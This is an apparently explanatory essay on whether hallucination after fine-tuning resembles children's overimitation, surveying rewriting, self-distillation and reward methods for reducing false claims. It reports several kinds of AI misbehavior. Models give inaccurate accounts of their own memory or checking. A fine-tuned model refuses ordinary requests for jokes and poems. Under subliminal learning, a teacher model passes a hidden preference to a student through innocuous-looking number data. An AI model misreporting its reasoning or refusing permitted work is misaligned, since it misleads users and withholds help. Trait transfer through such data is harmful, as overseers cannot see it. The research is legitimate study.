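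Training the model on its own mistakes thus did little harm here, perhaps because it was already inclined to make them. Another author's mistakes could do more damage. No one deliberately added useless or faulty steps in these experiments, so they cannot show whether the model would have copied a step it could recognize as useless or faulty. A direct test would add a recognizably pointless but harmless step, such as adding zero, to every worked solution in one training set but not in another. The researchers would first check that the base model can identify the step as pointless, then look for it in the trained models' solutions to new problems.

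Children copy more of a routine when an adult presents it as a convention, and *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* notes that they are also more likely to teach its inefficient actions to others. Unneeded steps could likewise pass from one model to the next when one model's answers are used as another's demonstrations, as they often are now.

### Claims about oneself

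A human author who writes "I checked this" or "I remember reading that" is reporting something they did, but a model that learns to write the same sentence may not have done it. In the York example, the model gives its confidence as "around 85% because I've heard this before". People often write this, and it may be loosely true of the model, whose pretraining data could have included texts about York and festivals.

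The researchers then changed the figure to 66% and left the stated reason unchanged. The edited response reads just as naturally, which suggests that the reason and the number are only loosely connected. A student model trained on it learns to give the same account of its own memory to justify a different confidence level.

This example does not show where the phrase came from. According to Qwen's technical report, the developers trained the 14-billion-parameter model to imitate larger Qwen models, so it may have copied such phrases from them. The larger models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which could have produced the phrases without any demonstration if it rewarded answers that sound well grounded. The smaller model could also have learned the phrases in pretraining, or it could have some internal signal of familiarity that they describe fairly well. To isolate imitation,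 researchers could fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same answers, adding claims such as "I checked this" to one set only. If only the copy trained on those claims then made them without having checked anything, the demonstrations would be the cause.

### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can also pass on something that no reader would find in its demonstrations. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 for models that share a base model, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, fine-tune a student on the numbers alone, without the instruction, and ask for its favorite animal. The student sometimes names the cat.

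One proposed explanation is that the model's outputs are entangled, so that making one token more likely also makes some unrelated tokens more likely. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which digits it is likely to produce. A student with the same internal connections can match those digits by moving toward the same preference. Other researchers found that the effect disappears if training skips the digits that the teacher and student would have predicted differently.

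Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*₀ fixed and trains a small addition to them:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* limits how complex the addition can be, and α sets its strength. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. With wolves as the favorite animal, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect also depended on Qwen's standard opening instruction, which the rank-32 student had trained with. Without it, that student mentioned wolves only 13% of the time.

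This may not hold for every model. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not publish the details of how that service trains them.

Subliminal learning differs from the other cases in this section because the trait is not part of the visible demonstration. A child who taps the box has seen an adult tap it, and a model that writes confident lists has trained on them. But a person would not learn to like cats by studying the teacher's numbers. An editor can remove a summary, a false birthplace or an unearned "certainly" from a demonstration, but would not find anything to remove by reading the numbers.

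## Limiting demonstrations to what the model can support

An editor also can't tell from reading a demonstration which of its facts the base model lacks, so removing them requires testing the model first. Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning is SFT on responses restricted to claims the base model can already support. Becker and colleagues compared four ways of producing such responses, using the Open Assistant prompts and the small Qwen base model described earlier. Others keep the demonstrations and change the training, or score the model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy.

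### Four ways to rewrite the demonstrations

FLAME, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces human answers with the model's own on prompts that call for factual knowledge. A classifier picks out these prompts. The base model is then given a few similar examples and generates a new answer, which becomes the training target. Other prompts, such as a request to summarize a passage, keep their human answers. The method rests on the assumption that a model's answers mostly reflect knowledge it already has.

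Evidence Rewrite adds a fact-check to this. The base model drafts an answer and then expands it. GPT-4o mini splits the result into claims, compares each with passages from Wikipedia, and writes a new answer from the claims that the passages support. If too little is left, it writes a refusal.

UNIT, a method by Wu and colleagues (2025), splits the human answer into claims and drops those the base model gives a low probability in context. This takes little computation, but the probability also depends on how the claim is worded and where it appears in the answer.

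Recall Rewrite also starts from the human answer, but it quizzes the base model about each claim. One Open Assistant prompt asks what dark matter is, and the human answer includes the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The method handles the claim in five steps:

1. GPT-5 mini extracts the claim from the answer and marks it as one that requires knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about the claim, such as what percentage of the matter in the universe is thought to be dark matter.
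3. The base model answers each question twice, giving ten answers.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. The claim stays if at least two of the five questions received a supporting answer and at most two received a contradicting one.

All ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all the mass and energy in the universe, not its share of the matter. The answers to all five questions contradicted the claim and none supported it, so it was deleted. The rewritten answer still describes dark matter as a hypothetical form of matter that does not interact with the electromagnetic field. The deleted claim was true, but training on it would have taught the model to state a figure it did not recall.

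The rule requires support from two questions because a single question can reveal the answer. It allows some contradictions because a vague question can have several right answers. It still makes mistakes, such as rejecting the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but three questions each received one answer naming the wrong city, which was one contradiction over the limit. A nearly identical claim in the same answer passed because its questions happened to mention that the previous capital was Kraków.

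### Fewer false claims and more refusals

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on each version of the data and tested it on the two benchmarks of 500 prompts introduced earlier. As before, the percentages leave out refusals:

| Training answers | WildHalu, supported | WildHalu, refusals | WildHalu, supported claims | Biography, supported | Biography, refusals | Biography, supported claims |
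|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 76.6% | 2 | 8,059 | 36.0% | 4 | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 6 | 7,882 | 34.0% | 6 | 5,066 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 0 | 8,111 | 45.1% | 3 | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 1 | 7,842 | 42.3% | 6 | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 6,157 | 56.2% | 252 | 2,561 |

Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable answers, but its model refused to write about half of the people in the Biography test and made about half as many supported claims as the model trained on the original answers. Judging by the percentages, unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. UNIT removed only about 2,900 unsupported claims, but almost no supported ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with a missing true one.

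Refusals again inflate the percentages, because the prompts the model still answers are easier. On the 248 people both models wrote about, the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims (56% true), while the model trained on the original answers averaged 14.7 and 15.6 (49% true). On the same people, the 20-point improvement on Biography therefore shrinks to about 7 or 8 points.

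Most of the refusals were justified. For 224 of the 252 people the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe, fewer than 40% of the other model's claims were true. The other model was mostly right about only one of the 252, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, although all 21 of the other model's claims about it were correct.

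Much of Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT seems to come from the refusals it adds to the training data. In another run, Becker and colleagues kept the same rule for claims but cut the demonstrated refusals from 302 to 100. The model then refused only 66 Biography prompts, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, a slightly smaller share than with UNIT. But demonstrated refusals are not sufficient, since models trained on all 302 refusals alongside unknown claims hardly refused at all.

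### Why self-written answers were not enough

FLAME did no better than the original human answers, although its demonstrations contained only what the base model had written. A base model also writes falsehoods, which FLAME turns into training targets. Checking claims against Wikipedia helped. Even without the step that expands the draft, Evidence Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 73.0% to 79.2% on WildHalu and from 34.0% to 37.8% on Biography.

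Lin and colleagues found that self-written answers modestly helped a 70-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model probably put more errors into its own training data, which may explain why its result differed. Self-written answers also leave out some facts that the model knows.

Evidence Rewrite checks whether a claim is true but not whether the model reliably recalls it, so a lucky guess passes the check and becomes a demonstration. Recall Rewrite doesn't check whether a claim is true, so it keeps a crowd worker's mistake if the base model shares it.

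### The cost of testing and rewriting

Recall Rewrite cost about $44 in GPT-5 mini usage for the 3,468 examples, not counting the base model's own answers. At that rate, a million examples would cost roughly $13,000. A developer could reuse the claims and questions for another base model, but would have to collect and judge new answers and rewrite the demonstrations again. Becker and colleagues consider the method more useful for diagnosis than as a complete recipe for preparing large datasets. Questions are also harder to write for answers that combine many facts with reasoning.

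The method also deletes claims that the model can support. Nearly a fifth of the 8,199 deleted claims had no contradicting answers. For instance, one claim was about "large language models", but the model's answers described "language models", so the judge counted them as unrelated. Another 392 claims, or about 5%, had support from at least six of the ten answers.

The rewriting step also introduced unnecessary refusals. In one prompt, the user said that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza. The original answer was a correct "no", and every claim in it passed. GPT-5 mini still replaced it with a statement that there was not enough information.

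Some of the 302 demonstrated refusals were responses to creative requests, such as "Tell me a funny joke!", and the fine-tuned model learned to refuse similar requests. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. These refusals account for its entire drop in score on that test. It averaged 68.9 over four general tests, covering instruction following, code, mathematics and common misconceptions, compared with 69.8 for the model trained on the original answers.

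### Keeping the demonstrations and changing the training

Rewriting removes unknown facts from the data, so it does not help a developer who wants the model to learn them. Kaplan and colleagues kept the facts in and tried to protect what the model already knew. In their method, which they call self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier copy of the same model. Unlike the teacher in the work on confidence described earlier, it sees no extra material.

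They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy. They then continue training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The extra term grows as the model's probabilities for each token move away from the frozen copy's, and λ sets how much this counts. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1. In the simplest version of the method, the loss for a single token is then lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the demonstration and the frozen copy:

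$$Q_t=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_{y_t}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,q_t$$

Here *q*_t is the frozen copy's probabilities. This is the general target of Xie and colleagues with γ_t equal to one half. Suppose the frozen copy gives Greece a probability of 0.04 as the location of Bergadena and Italy 0.30. Ordinary SFT raises Greece to nearly 1 and lowers Italy to nearly 0. With the extra term, Greece rises only to 0.52 and Italy falls only to 0.15. The model still learns to answer "Greece", but training suppresses Italy less, and the model needs Italy for its answer about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues sharpen the probabilities before comparing them, which changes the figures but still leaves the demonstrated answer with at least half of the probability.

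An additional test supports this explanation. When the extra term was applied only to the frozen copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, the model lost about 3 points on known facts. With 76 random tokens, it lost about 10, the same as with ordinary SFT. Preserving the probabilities of the plausible alternatives seems to be what protects the known facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried freezing parts of the network. The table shows how many of the unknown facts the model learned, and its accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data, which peaked at about 93% early in ordinary SFT:

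| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Updating feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Updating attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Methods that restrict changes to the weights, such as LoRA, reached at most 83%. Updating only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning the new ones. A developer who only wants to teach a way of answering could update just those layers without first testing what the model knows.

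Self-distillation worked about as well in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where it reduced the loss from 11–12 points to 2–3. Freezing everything except the attention block no longer protected the old facts in these larger models, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict the updates to one component of that block.

They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. They tracked its accuracy on 229 questions it had reliably answered before. The best score in any run was 86.9%. After five passes through the data, accuracy was 79.5% with ordinary SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when only the attention layers changed. The gap between ordinary SFT and self-distillation is about 13 questions.

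Ordinary SFT had reached the 86.9% accuracy after three passes, so stopping there would have avoided the loss of accuracy. But another model, acting as judge, rated its answers to instructions highest after the fourth pass, when accuracy had already fallen to 80.3%. At that point, the judge preferred the answers of the model trained with ordinary SFT to the dataset's own in 50.5% of comparisons. The figure was 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training. With 200 instructions, differences of one or two points may be noise.

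These results concern hallucination only in the narrow sense. The frozen copy has learned always to answer, so keeping the model close to it does not teach the model to abstain. Self-distillation and rewriting therefore address different problems, and a developer could combine them.

Training can also reduce the model's confidence in particular words. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) scores each sentence of a demonstration for how poorly supported it is, then penalizes high confidence in the factual words of poorly supported sentences. The penalty applies only if the demonstrated word would remain the model's first choice, so the model becomes less sure without switching to a different answer. The paper reports better factual accuracy than with ordinary SFT, but a heavier penalty weakens the model's general abilities. The scores measure how well the text is supported, not what the base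 model knows, so a true, well-supported fact that the model lacks would still be treated as safe.

### Scoring answers instead of copying them

Reinforcement learning avoids the need to find out in advance what the model knows, because the model's own answers reveal it. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

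$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$$

Answering scores better on average than abstaining, which earns 0 points, only when *p* is above 0.6. The model should therefore answer when it is more than 60% sure and otherwise abstain.

Kang and colleagues also tried a version in which abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer. The expected score for answering, 5*p* − 3, is then better than the −3 for abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess on a question with four options scores −1.75 on average. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained with this rule guessed more, while the model that could abstain without penalty abstained more. This matches the calculation, although it doesn't show that the second model switched at exactly 60%.

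Long answers are harder to score and usually require another model, called a reward model, to judge whether they are correct. The reward model can have the same problem as the model it trains. When Kang and colleagues trained one on data in which all the unfamiliar answers were correct, it tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct, which would encourage guessing. They therefore built reward models that avoid such overestimates. Training with these produced more factual biographies and plot summaries than SFT or training with ordinary reward models.

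OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, lets researchers see what later training does after SFT, because its developers published the model after each stage. The second stage trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely, and the third is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Becker and colleagues tested all three checkpoints, along with two models they had fine-tuned from the same base model:

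| Model | WildHalu, supported | Biography, supported | Biography, refusals | Biography, supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 77.9% | 30.7% | 9 | 4,638 |
| Official, after preference training | 76.6% | 45.7% | 200 | 5,230 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 51.8% | 229 | 4,860 |
| SFT on original Open Assistant answers | 77.9% | 37.3% | 3 | 5,347 |
| SFT with Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 47.3% | 120 | 3,730 |

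The later stages greatly increased refusals on Biography, but the official model still made slightly more supported claims than it had after SFT. Recall Rewrite led to about 1,600 fewer supported claims than training on the original answers. On WildHalu, where the later stages had little effect, Recall Rewrite did better than every official checkpoint. The official model was trained on different data, so the table cannot show which approach is better in general, and Becker and colleagues did not test whether the gains from Recall Rewrite and the later stages are additive.

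### How often leading models guess

The AA-Omniscience test, by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess at facts they do not know. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it counts the share that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

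The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a rate of 59% therefore gives a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions. A low rate also doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, the lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model when it was released.

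How often a model guesses can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A change in how readily the model abstains would explain this better than a large gain in knowledge.

We can't attribute any of these differences to SFT alone, because the models differ in their base models, demonstrations and later training. The OLMo checkpoints show that the later stages can turn a model that almost never refuses into one that refuses often. How much a model reasons before answering may also matter. To measure how much SFT contributes, a company would have to test its own model before and after each stage of training, as outsiders can already do with OLMo.

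## Testing the comparison premise by premise

Psychologists have discussed overimitation and language models together. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that a language model is a cultural technology rather than an intelligent agent. Like writing or a library, it gives people access to what others have found out.

Yiu and colleagues base their argument on a contrast between seeking truth and transmitting ideas. Perception, causal inference and scientific theories make predictions about the world that new evidence can overturn. Transmission passes an idea faithfully from one person to another, whether or not it is true. They use overimitation to show how the two can conflict. A child who copies every detail of a routine preserves it well, but has no causal understanding of it that later evidence could correct.

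They consider language models powerful tools for transmitting information, but say that nothing in the models' training is designed to seek truth. They object to the word "hallucination" because it implies that a model can distinguish true from false, which they deny. But they do not say that a hallucinating model is overimitating. They point out that children who want to learn a skill discard an adult's mistakes, failed attempts and inefficient actions, and they leave open whether models do the same.

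### The 2023 scores and what models have done since

Yiu and colleagues supported their view with two tests. In one, participants chose objects to solve problems such as drawing a circle without a compass, where the options were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. Adults chose the useful object 95.7% of the time, children aged 3 to 7 did so 85.2% of the time, and GPT-4 75.9%. The other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out its rule by experimenting. Language models of the time were given the children's results in words and failed to work out the rule.

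These scores are now out of date. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) noted that even in 2023 the gap between children and adults was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and children. They wrote 20 new problems, such as choosing a saucepan over a screwdriver to hammer a nail. GPT-4o scored 85% when asked to assess each object before choosing, almost the same as 100 adults. When it had to answer immediately, it scored about 12 points lower than the adults.

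Yiu and Gopnik have since helped to repeat the other test with newer models. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults and models run their own experiments on a simulated machine with four objects. They then had to name the objects that mattered and say whether the machine needed all of them or just one:

| | Machine needs all of them | Machine needs any one |
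|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 correct | 48 of 51 correct |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 correct | 24 of 24 correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 correct | 11 of 24 correct |

The paper concludes that models lag behind the best human explorers on the harder rule, but that group included only people chosen for their perfect scores. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and its successful runs on that rule took slightly fewer experiments. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that language-model agents reliably inferred the easier rule but failed on the harder one. GPT-5's result suggests that this failure was not a fixed limit of language models.

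Gopnik has kept her view. In a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she called four-year-olds "incredibly good" at thinking of something new and large models "terrible". She said she would reconsider if a system could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result. Exploring a simulated machine with four objects falls well short of that, but GPT-5 worked out an unfamiliar causal rule from evidence it gathered itself, which the 2023 models could not do.

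Imitation may even contribute to this ability. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that systems trained only on recorded data can learn strategies for experimenting and use them later, particularly if the data include explanations. Demonstrations can therefore teach a learner how to find things out, as well as what the demonstrator has already found.

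Whether models can innovate is a separate question from whether hallucination after SFT resembles overimitation. A close resemblance would require five things:

1. Both learners receive more than the goal requires.
2. Both copy the surplus.
3. Both could tell that it was surplus.
4. Both copy for similar reasons.
5. Copying is useful to both.

### Is there a surplus?

One way to check whether a step is surplus is to remove it and see whether the result is still achieved. The puzzle box still opens without the tap on the ceiling, and most short answers are just as good without a closing summary. But if someone asks where Maja Jager was born and the demonstrator replies with the town, deleting the town leaves no answer. The question requires that fact, even though the model lacks the knowledge to support it. Only optional details, such as a birthplace in an answer about someone's career, are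 surplus in the same sense as the tap.

The demonstration may also leave out part of the method. The child at the puzzle box sees every step, including the useless ones. A crowd worker who writes a biography may search for the person, compare two pages and correct a date, but the model trains only on the finished text. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, suggests that language-model training is closer to emulation than to true imitation. That seems right if the action is the research behind the text, because the model reproduces the result without the method, but wrong if the action is the text itself, since SFT rewards matching it word for word.

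### Do both copy it?

A child who overimitates repeats the action she saw. A model can do something similar by memorizing the answer to a training question. But when it invents a birthplace for someone who wasn't in the training questions, it makes a claim that no demonstrator made. It has copied the act of stating a birthplace and made up the place.

This still counts as copying if we describe the behavior generally enough, such as "when asked for a place, name one". Kang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment showed that the invented content also depends partly on the demonstrations. The equivalent in children would be a child who watches an adult enter a different code on each box, then enters a made-up code on a new one. The usual experiments don't test this, because the child's box works like the demonstrator's.

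Errors from interference don't fit even the general description. A model that places Milan in Greece after learning about invented towns has lost a fact or can no longer retrieve it. It hasn't copied a habit of answering, because it already answered questions about Milan. Overimitation has no obvious counterpart, since a child who learns to tap a box doesn't usually forget how to open other boxes.

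### Can a model tell what it knows?

The transparent box lets a child see that the tap does nothing. For a model, the equivalent would be some sign that it cannot support a claim. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, object to attributing knowledge to language models at all, because doing so treats the models as agents. However, the comparison needs only a signal inside the model that differs between claims it can and can't support, and that can affect what the model writes. It doesn't require knowledge in the full human sense.

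There is good evidence that models contain more information than they express. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. Then they trained a probe to judge from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. They measured knowledge of a fact as

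$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer ranks above the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
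| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's own probabilities rank three of these pairs correctly, so *K*, the share ranked correctly, is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight correctly, so its *K* is 1. Across all the questions, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best method using only the model's output probabilities (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

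The information was therefore present, much as the false ceiling is visible through the plastic. But a child only has to look, whereas the researchers had to train a classifier on labeled answers to read the information. The classifier was also of limited practical use, since using it to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Larger models store far more facts but still often fail to retrieve them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it. For the Oasis fact, two questions asked where the band played its first gig and two asked which band played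 its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34%. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored after one success but as known only if the model never failed. Still, the models could often pick out an answer that they failed to produce. A fact that counts as unknown in a fine-tuning experiment may therefore be stored, and training on it might teach the model to retrieve it rather than to guess. This is less likely in small models, since the smallest in the study, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store about 85% of the facts.

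These two studies mostly concern facts that are stored somewhere in the model. To avoid inventing a birthplace, the model must also detect when it has not stored one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Published figures for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 70% and 85%.

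That signal is useful, but a model that acts on it withholds many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with a separation of 71%, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. A model that got 750 of 1,000 questions right would therefore withhold 390 of those 750 answers. With a separation of 85%, it would still withhold about 210. Yona and colleagues argue that the signal may be too weak to do much better, particularly for rare facts, but others think that better probes will find a stronger one.

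Yona and colleagues also distinguish being wrong from being uncertain. A model is uncertain if it would give a different answer when asked again, and it could in principle report this without information about whether its answer is true. A model that would give the same wrong answer every time has no such uncertainty to report.

So a model can partly tell what it knows. When it has a clear sign that it lacks a fact and gives an answer anyway, the transparent box is a fair comparison. When it is consistently wrong, the opaque box fits better, and copying in that case is not overimitation. Many cases fall in between. Yiu and colleagues' claim that models do not distinguish true from false is therefore too strong, but it would also be too strong to say that a model that hallucinates could always have told that it lacked the fact.

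### Do they copy for similar reasons?

Children copy to learn, to please someone or to do something properly, and they copy differently when the demonstrator leaves or the task changes. Automatic causal encoding is the explanation for overimitation that most resembles SFT, because it doesn't depend on what the child wants from the adult. But causal encoding covers only deliberate actions, while standard SFT trains the model to reproduce everything the demonstrator wrote, including typing errors.

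This contrast needs care because the loss shapes the model during training, whereas a child's wish to please the adult is a motive that operates at the moment of copying. A fine-tuned model can also respond to context. For example, it can learn to be cautious about medicine and confident about films if its demonstrations were. But it would learn this because the pattern was in the data, not because it had any reason to trust one demonstrator more than another. In SFT, the people who choose the demonstrations mostly determine what the model copies.

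A teacher in the same room can also adjust to the child, for instance by skipping questions the child can already answer. Yona and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning dataset is fixed, while the right moment to express uncertainty depends on what the model knows at the time.

### Does copying serve both?

Faithful copying lets children acquire skills they can't yet explain. A cook who copies the long soak in the earlier recipe removes the poison even without knowing the soak's purpose, because the benefit comes from the soaking itself.

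Some of what SFT passes on works in the same way. A numbered list is as easy to read when a model writes it, and a method for solving equations gives the right result if the model follows it correctly. But a factual claim, such as a person's birthplace, helps the reader only if it is correct. The model can copy the confident form of the demonstrations, but it can't learn from that form where a new person was born.

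The consequences also differ. A useless tap takes a second and anyone watching can see it, but an invented fact is harder to notice. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* describes a suggestion that readers miss such errors because each error is the model's best guess at a likely answer, and so may sound more plausible than the truth.

A model with a search engine could also copy the demonstrator's research. If its demonstrations show someone looking up a birthplace before stating it, the model can do the same and benefit from it. But it might also search for facts it can already recall. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that search agents systematically overuse their tools. If demonstrations caused this, it would be closer to overimitation than stating a false birthplace is, because the search is unnecessary and the model might be able to tell. Other stages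 of training could equally be responsible.

### A child drilled on quiz answers

Imagine a six-year-old whose teacher drills her on 200 chemistry questions. She learns to answer "formic acid" when asked what some ants spray, with no idea what an acid is. Every question in the drill has an answer, and nobody ever says "I don't know". The teacher then asks her new chemistry questions, along with a few things about water and ice that she understood before the drill. The explanations discussed so far predict different behavior:

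| Explanation | New chemistry questions | What would change her answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned guessing | she names something that sounds like a chemical | practice at saying "I don't know" when she doesn't |
| Interference | no clear prediction, but she muddles similar things she knew before | drilling her on unrelated material instead |
| Causal encoding | she answers if she thinks answering is what earns the reward | seeing someone get the reward without answering |
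| Wish to be like the teacher | she guesses, especially in front of the teacher | a different person asking |
| Norm | she guesses because a quiz requires an answer, and objects if a puppet passes | asking outside the quiz |

If a student guessed only in front of the teacher or only during the quiz, her guessing would be social in a way that standard SFT is not. A model could also learn to guess only in quizzes, but its training data would have to include people admitting in other settings that they didn't know. If the student guessed with everyone and in every setting, she would look more like a model that had learned a general habit.

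This child is a better human parallel for a hallucinating model than the child at the puzzle box. Like the model, she has learned the form of a good answer without the knowledge behind it, and fills the form with something plausible. Her problem is closer to rote learning. She isn't overimitating, because the drilled answers were the right responses to the questions, and her new answers don't copy anything specific the teacher said.

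### A model that can prove a step useless

Suppose a model that writes short programs can also write a computer-checked proof that sorting a list of numbers twice gives the same result as sorting it once. Developers then fine-tune it on several thousand correct programs, 80% of which needlessly sort the list a second time.

Minimizing the SFT loss should lead the model to add the second sort to about 80% of its programs for new problems of the same kind, because that rate best matches the demonstrations. It gives no reason to expect the model to lose its ability to prove the sort useless. If the model still proves this when asked, it will resemble the children who tapped a lid and then rated the tap silly. If it now says the second sort is necessary, the result will look more like causal encoding, in which copying comes with a mistaken belief that the step is necessary. Neither learned guessing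 nor interference gives a reason to expect the extra step, because the programs contain no facts that the model lacks.

The developers could also test for selectivity. Suppose a note above each training program says whether an expert or a tired beginner wrote it, and the redundant second sort appears equally often in both groups of programs. A model that matches the data should include the second sort equally often under either note. Children, who tend to prefer competent demonstrators, might copy the expert more. Reinforcement learning could then remove the habit, but only if the score counted running time, since a score for correct output alone would not favor programs that omit the step.

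If the model copied the second sort of step and could still prove it useless, this would fit the definition of overimitation better than any hallucination does. The step would be unnecessary for a stated goal, the model would repeat that same step, and the proof would show that the model could tell it was unnecessary. This case would also avoid the difficulty that led Hoehl and colleagues to exclude speech, because a line of code is unnecessary if the program runs just as well without it.

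### Where the comparison holds

| | Corresponds | Does not correspond | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus in the demonstration | optional details, closing summaries | facts the question asks for | recognizably useless steps added on purpose |
| Copying the surplus | layout, tone, the habit of answering | invented content, errors from interference | whether children invent new versions of a useless step |
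| Being able to tell | cases with a clear internal sign that the fact is missing | consistent errors with no such sign | whether a model copies a step it can prove useless |
| Reasons for copying | causal encoding, in part | social motives, norms, choice of whom to copy | whether notes about the demonstrator change what a model copies |
| Usefulness of copying | formats and methods the learner can carry out | claims that need knowledge the learner lacks | whether demonstrations cause unneeded searches |
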